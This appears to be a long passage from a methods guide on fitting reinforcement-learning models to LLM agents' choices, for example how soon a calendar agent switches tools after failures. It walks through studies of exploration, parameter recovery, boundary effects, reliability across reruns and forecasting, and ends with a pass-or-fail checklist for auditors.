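Models also have trouble making deliberately random choices. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the choices were even, an attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls per model, the choices were so uneven that this attacker would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. In similar tests with Qwen3 models, changing the temperature didn't remove the bias,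 and extreme settings mostly produced unreadable answers. So an agent that decides in its reasoning to "try the other tool occasionally" may do so much more or less often than it intends. The problem may be smaller within a run, because Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its choices much more evenly when it could see all its earlier ones.

Raising the temperature can help a language model explore if the algorithm around it uses the added randomness for exploration. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used a language model in an algorithm related to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option and then picks the option with the highest. The language model drew these values. A higher temperature brought exploration closer to that of classic Thompson sampling, although the comparison had only 20 trials. Random draws are useful in this design because the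 values of poorly known options should vary more from draw to draw, so those options have the highest value more often.

### Working out the best choice and making another

An agent may explore too little even when it has calculated that it should explore. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's value, and press the button with the highest. It did this for 50 steps in each of 64 bandit tasks. In 87% of steps, the calculated values pointed to the right button. But even then, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the greedy one, meaning the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

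Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The "right" button is the one UCB would press, which isn't always the one with the highest average reward. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value, so it tries every button before it repeats any. Gemma erred largely by settling on familiar buttons too soon. In ordinary play with ten buttons, it had tried only about 65% of them after 50 steps. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB, so it was able to use the information once it had it.

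It's less clear that the model "knew" the right answer. In the example that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma correctly writes that the untried buttons have infinite values, but then states that green has the highest value, 1.47, and presses green. Its conclusion was therefore wrong before it acted. Schmied and colleagues still count this as knowing because they check only the values. One example can't show how many of the other failures were like this.

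Gu and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because models can't act randomly even when they have the right probabilities. That can't explain the gap here, because UCB's calculation determines the next press without any randomness. In weaker models, much of the problem is in the reasoning that precedes the action. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test of Qwen 2.5-7B with three options. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and its action followed that reasoning in 41.6% of those.

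If an auditor fitted the choice rule to Gemma's presses, φ would probably be low or negative, which would fairly describe an agent that stays with what it has tried. But φ would be much the same whether the agent never considered its uncertainty, calculated it wrongly, or calculated it correctly and then ignored it. The fit uses only choices and rewards, and these could be identical in all three cases.

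*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately estimated agents' beliefs and the values they placed on actions in small text-based grid worlds. Some failures seemed to come from how agents turned information into action, but the measurements couldn't identify the cause of each failure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) warns that if an agent is compared with an ideal player that can see things the agent can't, the agent's shortfall reflects both information it lacked and information it had but didn't use.

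As a simple test, an auditor can put the correct UCB values into the prompt. If the agent then picks the tool with the highest value, it was probably having trouble with the calculation. If it stays with its usual tool, a better calculation won't help, and the operator might do better to have the harness try each tool once at the start.

### Exploration in models of 2026

All of Zhang and colleagues' fitted values come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from counting what they do, not from estimating φ. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each task had three options worth an average of 75, 50 and 25 points, and only the options' names varied. Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

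When the item names were random strings, Gemini's regret was 0.15, the same as UCB's. In a clothing-recommendation task whose item names pointed to the wrong choice, Gemini's regret rose to 0.56. Qwen3's rose from 0.16 to 0.86 in the same comparison. Gemini still performed well with misleading names in most of the other tasks, so the newer model was less easily misled. Each condition had only ten runs.

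Option names like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" would distort a fit. Zhang and colleagues' learner starts with the same expectation for every option, but an agent that reads these names presumably doesn't. If it then keeps choosing the grassland, the effect of the names may be mistaken for a low φ or a high ρ. The auditor can avoid this by using neutral names or by estimating a separate starting value for each name.

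The sign of the reward also mattered. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try something else after a negative reward than after a positive one, while Gemini showed this only in the clothing task. Austin and colleagues attribute the effect to the reward scales that are common in training data. An ordinary learner that initially expects zero reward would behave similarly, because one negative reward makes every untried option look better. Either way, an agent may explore more if the operator logs a failed call as −1 instead of 0.

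The auditor of the calendar agent could start with made-up tool names and then repeat the runs with the operator's real names and error codes. If the operator calls the tools "primary" and "backup", the agent may rarely try the backup, whatever its φ was in the first runs.

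## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

The auditor now has several estimates for the calendar agent, perhaps an α− of 0.1 and a β of 5, but doesn't yet know whether they can be trusted. It makes sense to start with the first four checks, which need no new calls to the agent because they use simulated players or choices the auditor already has.

### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery tests the task and the fitting method, and the auditor can run it before the agent makes any choices. The auditor picks values for α+, α− and β, simulates players with those values on the planned task, fits the model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the original values. A large mismatch means the task is unsuitable or the runs are too short. Estimates from the agent's own choices won't be any more accurate, because the simulated players follow the model exactly and the agent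 probably doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on their model of exploration by simulating 100 players who each made 300 choices in the drifting task. The players' average uncertainty bonus φ was 0.879, and the fitted value was 0.872. For β the true and fitted averages were 0.168 and 0.171, and for the repetition bonus ρ they were 5.45 and 5.41. The printed 90% interval for φ looks too narrow. It extends only 0.04 either way, but the players' φ had a standard deviation of 0.85, so an average over 100 of them is uncertain by about 0.14 either way.

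The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues chose simulated values to match their human estimates. In the same task, the language models' average φ ranged from −2.5 to −10.5, or from almost 4 to 13 standard deviations below the simulated average. Each language-model condition also had 15 runs, not 100. The check therefore supports the human estimates, but it doesn't show that the method could recover a φ of −8 from 15 runs of a noisy agent. After fitting, an auditor should repeat the recovery with simulated values around the agent's own estimates and the same number of runs.

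Group averages are also easier to recover than individual values. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 people making 160 choices each in a bandit task. Fitting each person separately gave estimates that correlated with the true values at 0.79 for the learning rate from losses, but only 0.48 for the learning rate from gains. Hierarchical fitting raised these correlations to 0.87 and 0.63.

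The gain rate is probably harder to recover because it was high, averaging 0.70. Two wins in a row raise an option's value from zero to 0.84 with a gain rate of 0.6, and to 0.99 with a rate of 0.9. At the average β in that simulation, the player would then repeat its choice 98.8% or 99.5% of the time, and 160 choices are too few to distinguish those two percentages. The α+ of 0.87 reported for Claude v1.3 is in the same range, so its exact value deserves less confidence than the model's α−.

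Parameter recovery can fail even when the fitted model is correct. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who took their preferred option 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Xie then fitted the correct type of model to 150 choices from each player. For 85% to 97% of players, depending on the condition, several combinations of parameters gave exactly the same fit. A small change in the learning rate often left the preferred option the same on every trial, so the fit didn't change. Language models that choose almost deterministically could well cause the same problem.

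### Testing the fit on known algorithms

Recovery assumes the agent belongs to the family of players the model describes. A harder test is to fit the model to players outside that family whose behaviour the auditor controls. This detects parameters that respond to something other than what their names suggest.

Zhang and colleagues used the ε-greedy algorithm, which picks a random machine with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far. Its choices don't depend on uncertainty, so it has no directed exploration. They tested ten values of ε in games of 300 choices between two machines with fixed average payouts. The table shows four of the ten fits.

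| Probability of a random pick (ε) | β | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 |

The inverse temperature β passes the test because it falls at every step, so it would rank all ten versions correctly by how randomly they choose. The uncertainty bonus φ fails because it makes an algorithm that picks at random nine times out of ten look intensely curious. φ expresses the effect of uncertainty in points of reward, so when reward hardly affects the choices, even a slight statistical link between uncertainty and choice produces a huge φ.

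Zhang and colleagues say the parameters only project behaviour onto an interpretable scale, and they conclude that the results match how the algorithms work. That conclusion is fair for β. When they also varied the size of the uncertainty bonus in UCB, φ stayed positive, as it should, but β fell as the bonus grew. An increase in directed exploration therefore looked partly like an increase in random exploration.

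For the calendar agent, the auditor can write three short scripts that switch tools after one, three and six failures in a row, and run them through the same task and fitting procedure. The estimated α− should be highest for the first script and lowest for the last. If it isn't, the auditor can't use α− to rank real agents by how soon they switch.

### Estimates at a boundary

An estimate at the edge of its permitted range often reflects the range more than the agent. For example, Wang and colleagues capped β at 5. When both planets held gold on 25% of visits, every group estimate for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 was above 4.998. When one planet was better, all but one of the estimates were above 4.98.

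The size of β depends on the units of reward, so the auditor has to know how the researchers coded the gold. The prompt described a find as 100 gold coins, but the reported totals are about 25 per 100 visits when a quarter of visits held gold, so a find counted as 1. The fit almost certainly used the same coding. If a find had counted as 100, one find would have created a value gap of 10 even at a learning rate of 0.1, and a β of 5 would have made switching practically impossible. The models did sometimes switch, so the estimated β would have been far below the cap.

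With rewards of 0 and 1, the cap is too low for the behaviour. A model that stays on one of the equal planets comes to expect about 0.25 from it, while an unvisited planet keeps its starting value of zero. With a gap of 0.25 and a β of 5, the chance of repeating the choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) = 78%

The fitted model should therefore switch on about 22% of visits. At the least random text-generation setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after about 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. β would have to be about 14 to produce 3% switching from that gap. If the language model had also found gold on the other planet, the gap would be smaller and the mismatch worse. The mismatch is much smaller when the better planet pays 75% of the time, because with a gap of 0.75 the fitted model can repeat its choice 98% of the time even with β at its cap.

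Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates as real "over-determinism" and deny that the boundary distorted them. But in their closing section they acknowledge that a misspecified model could have caused the ceiling, and they suggest adding perseveration or a separate term for format errors. Misspecification deserves more weight than they give it, because an agent that tends to repeat its choices can look like one that closely follows its learned values. The fitted learning rates are doubtful for the same reason.

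They also report near-zero reliability for β in the equal-planet condition. As they point out, this follows from the ceiling, since runs with identical estimates can't differ consistently.

The auditor can address this in minutes by raising the cap on β and refitting the same choices (Schaaf and colleagues allowed values up to 20). If the estimate rises with the cap, the auditor should report only that β is high and fit a model that includes repetition before saying anything about learning.

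### Letting the fitted model play

A model can predict an agent's choices well and still behave nothing like the agent when it generates choices on its own. During prediction, the model is given the agent's real history before every choice, so its errors don't accumulate as they do when it runs on its own choices.

In the reversal task of *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a rule that only repeats earlier choices predicted simulated learners reasonably well but couldn't reproduce the reversal in their choices. For example, suppose a player switches machines on 5 of 99 opportunities. A rule that repeats the previous choice 95% of the time assigns the player's choices a geometric mean probability of 82%. But when the rule generates its own choices from a random start, it chooses each machine half the time on average, both before and after the reversal.

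Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on human choices, showed the same weakness. It predicted the simulated learners better than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, yet Llama's play came closer to reproducing their reversal. On the horizon task, Centaur predicted people about as well as a purpose-built learning model. But when it played by itself, the number of choices remaining didn't affect its choices the way it affects people's.

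*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* applied this check to models fitted to data from language-model agents, dated August to October 2025. In one of its games, the agent plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers drew 2,000 sets of parameter values from each fit and simulated a full dataset with each set. A fit passed on a measure if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real one.

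| Player | Best-fitting model | Worked: real | Worked: simulated | Switched: real | Switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anticipates the employer's reactions | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Anticipates the employer's reactions | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |

Simulations from the model fitted to DeepSeek behaved differently from DeepSeek itself. The simulated learners gradually learned that working was rewarded and earned an average of 0.54 per round, while DeepSeek kept shirking and earned 0.36. An auditor who relied on the fitted learning rate would have predicted that the agent would adapt, which is the mistake that would hurt the calendar operator.

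GPT-5's fit passed the checks on how often the agent worked and how much it earned, but failed the check on how often it switched. The auditor therefore has to choose measures that matter to the operator. For the calendar agent, these would be the number of failed calls before the first switch and the share of runs in which the agent never switches.

### Changing the feedback

When outcomes change, a fitted model's predictions should also change in the way the agent's choices do. Good prediction doesn't guarantee this, because past choices contain much of the information in past rewards. For example, a player who keeps returning to one slot machine has probably been winning there, so a model could predict the player's next choice from past choices without using the rewards.

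Xie measured the problem with artificial players whose true rule was known. Xie trained several predictors on the players' choices and rewards in a task with four machines whose payoffs drifted, then tested each predictor on histories that kept the same choices but used another player's rewards. Xie also applied the true rule to these altered histories to determine how much the predictions should change.

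When the players chose purely by learned value, the true rule gave their actual choices a typical probability of 70% with the real rewards and 9% with the swapped ones. Swapping the rewards lowered the figure for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B only from 68% to 56%, and for a small transformer from 63% to 58%. A separate copy of Llama that Xie trained without any rewards still reached 62%.

A plain Rescorla-Wagner model predicted worst, at 57%, but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's than any neural network's did. Its average error was 0.41, compared with 0.50 to 0.59 for the networks. A simple model isn't always the safer choice, though. In a second task, where players searched a grid of 25 locations, the fine-tuned Llama beat the Rescorla-Wagner model on both measures.

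The swapped histories are somewhat unnatural, because they contain choices that the player would not have made after those rewards. The true rule's fall in the first task was also especially steep because the rule gave each unfavoured machine a probability of only 2.5%. Even so, a predictor's weak reaction to rewards doesn't show that the player ignored them.

An auditor can run this check on the real agent instead of an artificial player by altering the agent's history. Suppose the fitted model has an α− of 0.1 and a β of 5, and the agent's history implies values of 0.9 for its usual tool and 0.5 for the other. Three more failures should lower the chance of repeating from 88% to 69%. The auditor shows the agent the original history and the one with three more failures, 200 times each, and counts its next calls. If the agent repeats 88% and 86% of the time, the fitted model greatly overestimates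 its reaction to failure. Random variation in 200 samples is only two or three percentage points, too little to hide a 19-point drop. Editing just the last few outcomes keeps the history plausible.

### Repeating the measurement

The last checks repeat the whole measurement, first with nothing changed, then with a reworded prompt, and again whenever the model changes. Psychologists usually express repeatability as an intraclass correlation:

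reliability = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + error variance)

This coefficient can mislead an auditor who treats runs as subjects. Suppose α− has a standard deviation of 0.15 between people, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.90. If the true α− has a standard deviation of only 0.01 between runs of one agent, the reliability falls to 0.04, because the runs hardly differ, even though the measurement is just as precise. It's better to use whole agents as the subjects, or to report how far α− moved between repeats.

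Near-identical runs can also make the fit unstable. In the mentalization study, the estimated variance between runs was close to zero for every group of language-model agents, and the group estimates were unstable when the researchers first fitted them with the same broad priors as the human group. DeepSeek under the plain prompt switched on only 0.4% of rounds, or about 30 times in 7,500 choices across 50 runs. The researchers also tested whether each parameter was linked to the behaviour it should control, and concluded that the results were interpretable only for people. Fifty near-copies of a run contain little more information than one, which is another reason to vary the payouts and the order of options.

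Human retests indicate how reliable even a careful measurement is likely to be. Schaaf and colleagues tested 69 people on a bandit task twice, five weeks apart. With hierarchical fitting, the reliability was 0.22 for both learning rates and 0.42 for β. Simulated people with fixed parameters scored between 0.62 and 0.86, so fitting noise explains only part of the low reliability. The simple rate of switching after a loss was more reliable, at 0.48, which is a good reason to report it alongside α−. In a reversal task with 47 people, the reliability was 0.56 for the learning rate from losses but close to zero for the rate from gains.

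Other studies disagree about how stable the learning rates are, so an auditor can't use a reliability figure from another task. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, retested people after two weeks on four machines with drifting odds. Reliability was 0.60 for the reward learning rate and 0.63 for the punishment learning rate, rising to 0.71 and 0.85 when they fitted both sessions together. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports 0.53 for losses and 0.23 for wins. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, the punishment learning rate had a correlation of −0.45 between sessions, so people with high rates the first time tended to have low ones the second time.

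Mkrtchian and colleagues also found that a person's parameters from the first session predicted that person's choices in the second session better than other people's parameters did. This test suits agents well, and an auditor with several agents can run it with two sessions a week apart. If an agent's own parameters predict its choices no better than another agent's do, the profile doesn't distinguish the two agents.

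People also change with practice. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, sensitivity to reward and to punishment almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, and then levelled off. An agent can practise only if it keeps its memory between runs, so the auditor should clear the memory before each repeat. If the operator will let the agent accumulate experience, the auditor should instead test it both with and without that memory.

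Rewording the prompt can change which cognitive model fits an agent best, as well as the parameter values. In the mentalization study, one version asked the agent to predict its opponent's move before choosing. With that addition, DeepSeek's share of rounds spent working rose from 1% to 40%, and its best-fitting model changed from reinforcement learning to one that tracks the opponent's moves. GPT-4.1's switching rate rose from 4% to 70%, and its best-fitting model changed too. A learning rate estimated under the original prompt therefore has no direct counterpart under the new one.

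This was a new instruction, so ordinary paraphrases should have a smaller effect. The auditor can write five paraphrases and fit each one separately. If α− varies as much between paraphrases as between agents, the auditor can't rank the agents.

Model updates can invalidate an estimate without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues list the version and date of every model they used; in April 2025, the service name "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek-V3-0324. The mentalization study used the same service name from August to October 2025 but gives no version. Dated names, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", are much safer. The auditor should also record the harness version and reasoning setting.

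A small repeat test can detect large changes. If 20 runs contain 500 losses and the agent previously switched after 10% of losses, a rise to 15% is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because choices within a run depend on one another, so a borderline result calls for more runs.

### A pass-or-fail list

The thresholds below are only reasonable starting points, and the auditor should set the final values before seeing any results. If an estimate fails any of the first five checks, the auditor can still report how often the agent switched after failures, but shouldn't describe the estimate as a learning disposition. An estimate that passes every check is sound for this task but may not carry over to real calendar software.

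| Check | Pass | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery | Near the agent's own estimates, recovery errors are smaller than the difference the audit will report | The task is unsuitable or there are too few choices |
| Known algorithms | The fit ranks scripted players correctly | The parameter measures something else |
| Boundary | Doubling the limit leaves the estimate in place | The estimate is only a bound |
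| Simulation | Simulated switching after failures is within 5 percentage points of the agent's | The model describes a different player |
| Changed feedback | The agent's reaction matches the predicted one within sampling error | The fit misstates how the agent responds to outcomes |
| Reruns and paraphrases | The estimate moves less than the difference between agents | The audit can't rank the agents |
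| Version | The tested model, prompt and harness are the ones in use | The auditor has to measure again |

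## Forecasting how the agent will adapt outside the task

A fitted profile helps the calendar operator only if it yields a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose the agent has the learning rates that Schubert and colleagues estimated for Claude v1.3, 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. It starts by expecting 0.5 from each of two tools, and its first call to tool A succeeds.

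The success raises A's value to 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.935. Each later failure multiplies the value by 0.9, so it falls to 0.842, 0.757, 0.682, 0.613, 0.552 and 0.497. A's value drops below B's, which is still 0.5, only after the sixth failure. An agent with both learning rates at 0.5 would value A at 0.75 after the success and 0.375 after one failure.

The forecast is therefore six failures for the first agent and one for the second. But the operator can observe an agent's calls but not its values, and an agent with a low inverse temperature will often try B while its value for A is still higher. The table shows the calculated chance that an agent has gone back to A after every failure so far.

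| Failures in a row | Rates 0.87 and 0.10, β = 5 | Rates 0.87 and 0.10, β = 20 | Both rates 0.5, β = 5 | Both rates 0.5, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | over 99% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 66% | 99% | 6% | under 1% |
| 3 | 47% | 97% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4 | 30% | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 65% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 6 | 8% | 31% | under 1% | under 1% |

The optimistic agent has probably tried B by the third failure if β is 5, but its first switch is most likely to come after the sixth if β is 20. So the forecast depends on β as well as the learning rates, and it should be a distribution over many runs, since a single number would be wrong most of the time.

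Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a measurement passes this kind of test. Mata, Frey and colleagues define it in *Risk preference* (2018) as a trait's power to forecast behaviour.

### What has to carry over

The numbers above come from a game with two labelled options and a score after every choice. A coding or purchasing agent has neither, so the auditor has to decide what counts as an option and what counts as a score. These decisions can change the forecast more than the learning rates do.

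The auditor first has to decide what counts as reward. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, uses the standard reinforcement learning setup, in which the environment returns a reward after each action, but a coding agent gets a test log. Suppose its usual approach to a bug now passes seven out of ten tests on every attempt. If the agent treats this as a reward of 0.7, the value of the approach settles at 0.7 and never falls below 0.5, so the forecast is that the agent never switches. If it treats anything short of a full pass as a failure, the forecast is that it switches after six attempts. The auditor can find out which assumption is closer by including partial successes in the bandit task.

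Rewards can also arrive late. If a purchasing agent orders every day from a supplier that takes a week to deliver, it will have placed about a dozen orders before it learns of the sixth bad one.

The auditor also has to know what the agent counts as a separate option. Suppose a supplier delivers one good order of paper and one of toner, then spoils the next four orders of each. If the agent keeps one value for the supplier, two successes and eight failures leave that value at 0.43, and the agent starts to prefer a rival at 0.5. If it keeps separate values for paper and toner, each stands at 0.61 and it stays with the supplier. The problem is worse with coding agents. An agent that treats every slightly different patch as a new option never counts the failures against the idea behind the patches, so it could keep trying variants for a very long time.

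The forecast also depends on the agent's memory. If the harness shows the agent only the last three outcomes, the agent no longer sees the early success after the third failure. Three failures from a starting value of 0.5 give 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, so the forecast falls from six failures to three. A harness that condenses the history into a note such as "tool A works" could raise the forecast instead.

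### Forecasting with the wrong model

A forecast only requires a language model to behave as if it stored a value for each tool, though it almost certainly doesn't. Work on preferences gives this approach some support. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as animals and public policy. The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome and used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least 89% of the time for every model in every area.

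But that test used the same kind of choices as the fit. In later behavioural experiments, the preferences failed to work as incentives, which the paper calls a "utility-behavior gap".

Predicting behavior under changed conditions is hard because two different algorithms can produce the same behavior throughout the original task. Suppose the calendar agent actually counts successes and failures, weighing its whole history equally like a Bayesian learner, and starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After six successes, both this counter and the optimistic learner need seven failures before the tool's value drops below 0.5. After a hundred successes, the learner still needs seven, but the counter needs 101. A calendar tool can work for months before it breaks, but a bandit task with frequent reversals may never produce a long winning streak, so its data can't show which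 algorithm the agent resembles.

More runs of the same task wouldn't help. The auditor has to add long streaks to the task or accept that the forecast covers only tools with a short history.

The agent may also switch to a different way of deciding. A message saying that the account no longer exists makes further attempts pointless, and an agent that understands it can leave at once, whatever its α−. Defenders of simple models can reply that many real errors carry little information. That seems fair for bare timeouts, which are not so different from a slot machine that pays nothing, but the forecast should name the kinds of error it covers.

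*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close to forecasting behavior in advance under changed conditions. The researchers fitted preferences using only the language models' answers to elicitation questions, then predicted the outcomes of games without adjusting anything to the game choices. They compared predictions with results only for the final round of each game, when players have nothing left to plan for. Even then, the predictions were inaccurate, most consistently for the player's own monetary payoff. The size of the errors for the partner's payoff and for the environment varied by game and language model.

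### When old options meet in new choices

Hayes and colleagues ran a test closer to learning, in which agents first learned about slot machines in fixed groups and then chose between machines from different groups. They ran all four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in March and April 2024 at a sampling temperature of zero.

Hayes and colleagues used five bandit tasks, all adapted from experiments with people. In the learning phase, the agent made 48 to 60 choices between machines presented in pairs or, occasionally, threes. After each choice, it saw what every machine in the group had paid, including those it hadn't chosen. In the test that followed, it chose between every possible pair of machines without feedback. There were two prompts, one that only listed the outcomes and one that also compared them explicitly after each round. Each combination of task, model and prompt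 was run 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

One task had four pairs of machines, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The $18 machine is the better one in its pair, while the $21 machine is the worse one in its pair. Given a choice between these two, an agent that has learned the amounts will take the $21 machine, but one that has learned only which machine in each pair usually pays more will take the $18 machine.

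The agents favoured machines that had the better standing in their old pairs. In this task, a player who always took the higher-paying machine would make that choice 62.5% of the time. The language models made it 72% of the time with the plain prompt and 93% with the comparisons. Across all tasks and models, the comparisons raised the share of best choices from 74.6% to 81.5% in the learning phase but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the test. Llama 2 was the exception and did slightly better in the test with the comparisons.

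To capture the bias, Hayes and colleagues let the agent learn from a mixture of two quantities:

v = (1 − ω) × (absolute reward) + ω × (relative reward)

The absolute reward is the payout's position within the range of all payouts so far, from 0 to 1. The relative reward is its position within the current round's range, so in a pair the better outcome gets 1 and the worse gets 0. The weight on relative reward, ω, averaged 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. If payouts range from $12 to $39, then $18 has an absolute reward of 0.22 and $21 has 0.33. With ω at 0.26, an $18 machine that was the better of its pair has a value of about 0.42, while a $21 machine that was the worse of its pair has a value of about 0.25.

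A purchasing agent could make the same mistake. It might learn which of two couriers is better in each of several cities, then choose badly when couriers from different cities compete for one job. An auditor who had fitted only learning rates and an inverse temperature could not predict this.

The study fitted its models to the test choices as well as the learning choices, so it doesn't show that a fitted model can forecast new choices. Some of the candidate models had separate inverse temperatures for the two phases, averaging about 20 for learning and 11 for the test. An advance forecast would have used the learning phase alone, and it would probably have failed in the task with the four pairs. The payouts in every pair there differ by $3, so a higher ω widens the gap in value equally across pairs, which has almost the same effect on choices as a higher β. To estimate ω beforehand, an auditor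 needs some pairs whose payouts differ by a little and others whose payouts differ by a lot.

The bias may also be weaker in current agents. All four models answered without explaining their choice, and Hayes and colleagues report that in their earlier work the bias almost disappeared when models first estimated the expected payoffs. An agent that reasons before it acts might make those estimates unprompted.

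In a further experiment, they examined the internal activity of a fifth model, Gemma 7B, which had no fine-tuning and showed the same bias in the task with the four pairs. Over 100 runs of the test, they recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in its final hidden layer just before each choice, and regressed each unit's activity on the differences in absolute and relative value between the two machines. With the plain prompt, relative value significantly predicted the activity of 3% of the units, and absolute value 19%. With the comparisons, relative value did so for 72% and absolute value for 2%. The prompt therefore changed what the layer encoded. However, the final layer comes right before the answer, so some of this activity may reflect the choice Gemma was about to make.

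### Surveys, lotteries and advice

The most thorough test of predictive validity in language models is about attitudes to risk, not learning rates. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) began with 54 models from six developers, all released between January 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 25 were excluded because they made too many errors on basic risk questions or answered too inconsistently, which left 29.

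Each model took three kinds of test. The first was surveys, with questions such as how likely the model would be to take a skydiving class. The second was lotteries, in which the model chose between a gamble and a certain payment. The third was meant to resemble real use, and its main version had 508 dilemmas that 254 people wrote about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Fish and colleagues used another language model to judge how risky each model's advice was. They also measured whether each model preferred replies from Grok 4.20, which tends to favour risk, or from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra.

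Survey scores predicted both the advice that models wrote and the advice they preferred, but lottery scores predicted neither. With small stakes, many models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose whichever option had the higher expected value, so models with quite different attitudes to risk got the same score. With stakes of $1,000 or more, the models' scores differed but still didn't predict their advice. Claude Opus 5, for instance, was fairly adventurous in the survey but advised taking a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million.

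This is also a concern for bandit tasks, which have good strategies that a capable model can work out. A model's choices in them may reflect its skill at the task more than how it tends to behave elsewhere.

The survey accounted for 28% of the variation between models in the advice they preferred, compared with less than 2% of the variation between people. The result was similar under different prompts. But when models used the least reasoning, the link between the survey and the advice they wrote was no longer distinguishable from zero.

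Fish and colleagues then tried their method on seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Two failed the entry checks. Fish and colleagues write that the other five fitted the old trend "loosely". Five models are too few to conclude much more, but the design is right because the trend line was set before the new scores came in.

Their published scores can also be used to test a much simpler forecast, which guesses each model's preference from the average of the same developer's other models. All seven Claude models preferred riskier advice than any of the ten OpenAI models, and this forecast cuts the squared error by about 63% compared with guessing the average of all the other models. (One developer had only one model left, so that model gets the overall average.) The survey cuts the error by 28%, even though its trend line was fitted to the same models.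 For the advice that models wrote, the developer average cuts the error by about 20% and the survey by about 15%. The survey may still be useful for a model from a new developer, but it's unclear that it would add anything for a new Claude model.

### The same people in different tasks

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, 291 participants aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of two boxes and sometimes switched boxes. In another, participants learned which of three buttons went with each picture. Most of their fitted parameters carried over poorly between tasks. For example, the average learning rate from bad outcomes was 0.62 with the boxes and 0.03 with the pictures.

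Starting from a value of 0.935, those rates would forecast a switch after one failure and after 21 failures, respectively. The second forecast is more plausible than it looks, because the model for the picture task had a separate working-memory component that could handle quick corrections. A learning rate therefore makes sense only together with the rest of the model it came from.

The ranking of people didn't carry over between tasks either. People with a high learning rate from bad outcomes in one task tended to have a low one in the other, though this link fell just short of significance. Simulated players with the same parameters in every task showed a clear positive link, so noisy fitting can't explain why people didn't. A better explanation is that people adapted to each task. In the picture task, the wrong button was never rewarded and the right one always was, so every error was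 informative. In the box task, the right box was empty a quarter of the time, so a bad outcome didn't always mean a wrong choice.

Noise in choice carried over better between tasks. After adjusting for age, the standardised coefficients linking the tasks were 0.28 and 0.19 for the two more similar pairs, but 0.04 for the least similar pair. Language models may be no more consistent across tasks than people, because estimates of their exploration change so much from one task to another.

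Behavioural tasks have also been poor measures of risk-taking. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults. The behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another and 0.03 with reports of real risky activities such as smoking and gambling. Questionnaires about attitudes to risk averaged 0.20 and 0.13. Over six months, the average test-retest correlation was 0.46 for the tasks and 0.68 for the questionnaires. A later meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, puts reliability at 0.25 for behavioural measures and 0.61 for questionnaires.

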